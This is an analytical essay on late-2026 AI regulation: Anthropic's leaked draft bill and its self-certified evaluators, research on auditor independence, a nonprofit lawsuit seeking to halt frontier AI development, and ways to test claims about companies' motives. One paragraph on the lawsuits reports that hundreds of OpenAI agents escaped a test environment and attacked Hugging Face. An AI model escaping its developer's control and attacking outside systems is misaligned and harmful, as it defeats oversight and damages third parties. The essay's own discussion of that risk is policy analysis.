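In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. The bill would also override some state AI laws, though not those on child safety or civil rights.

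Safety advocates were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on security and on AI systems that do AI research, but concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won.

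That sounds like the regulatory decoy, but the draft doesn't fit the usual story of established firms using regulation to keep out newcomers. A company with that aim would want expensive licences, like those Altman proposed in 2023, and self-certified evaluators would be cheap for everyone. The draft better fits the theory that a company offers weak rules to head off strong ones.

The draft would also have let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied the same problem among factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random,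 paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. People who want audits of AI companies, for whatever reason, should therefore care a great deal about who chooses and pays the auditors.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that lawmakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that offering such a weak starting point was a bad sign. In December Amodei admitted that the draft would have overridden too many state laws, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He said Anthropic would support mandatory audits and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum, so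 that states could go further. The bill he described would still not help the baristas, but Congress will give him a chance to show that he would support it.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the case. The coalition crosses the usual divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Public Citizen has long campaigned against corporate power, and another plaintiff, the Heat Initiative, works on children's safety online, while their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

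The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers many kinds of unlawful and unfair business practices. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, and these groups say they had to divert resources from other work. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

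Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accepts the companies' warnings as sincere and uses them as evidence. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's admission to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Warnings that help a company look powerful can therefore also be used against it in court, which weakens the idea that they only serve the company. However, a warning to investors also protects a company if shareholders later sue.

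Both this suit and a separate one by California discuss an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profits present the attack as a sign that companies can't control their systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models without proper oversight. That explanation is much closer to how ethics scholars describe such events. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control. Liability would give the company a reason to fix both problems.

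A freeze would address concentrated power less fully, because the five defendants would keep their present models, data centres and customers. But the order would not bind other companies, which could catch up and continue the race. Competition law can also work against a slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have accused four companies of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow down together.

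### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some claims about companies' motives can be checked against evidence. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation. That supports the suspicion that companies want rules mainly on their own terms. But OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that would have applied mainly to the largest developers. This is evidence against the simpler claim that big companies welcome regulation because it hurts small ones.

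Researchers could also work out who gains from a proposed rule. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, that would take half the revenue of a company earning $20 million but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's, at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate. Exempting small developers would remove this advantage for large ones. Share prices might also provide evidence. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei published his November essay. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, or they may have been reacting to something else. Finding out would require comparing the shares of several AI companies across many such announcements.

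The effect of funding is harder to study because safety and ethics researchers choose their employers and donors partly based on what they already believe. Comparing researchers' conclusions before and after they take a company's money would still be useful.

Other disagreements would remain. Suppose everyone accepted that a licensing law would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% but leave three companies in control of AI for decades. Someone who cares most about survival would probably support the law. Someone who thinks nobody should hold so much power without consent might insist on public ownership first, even if the delay kept the risk at 2% for longer.
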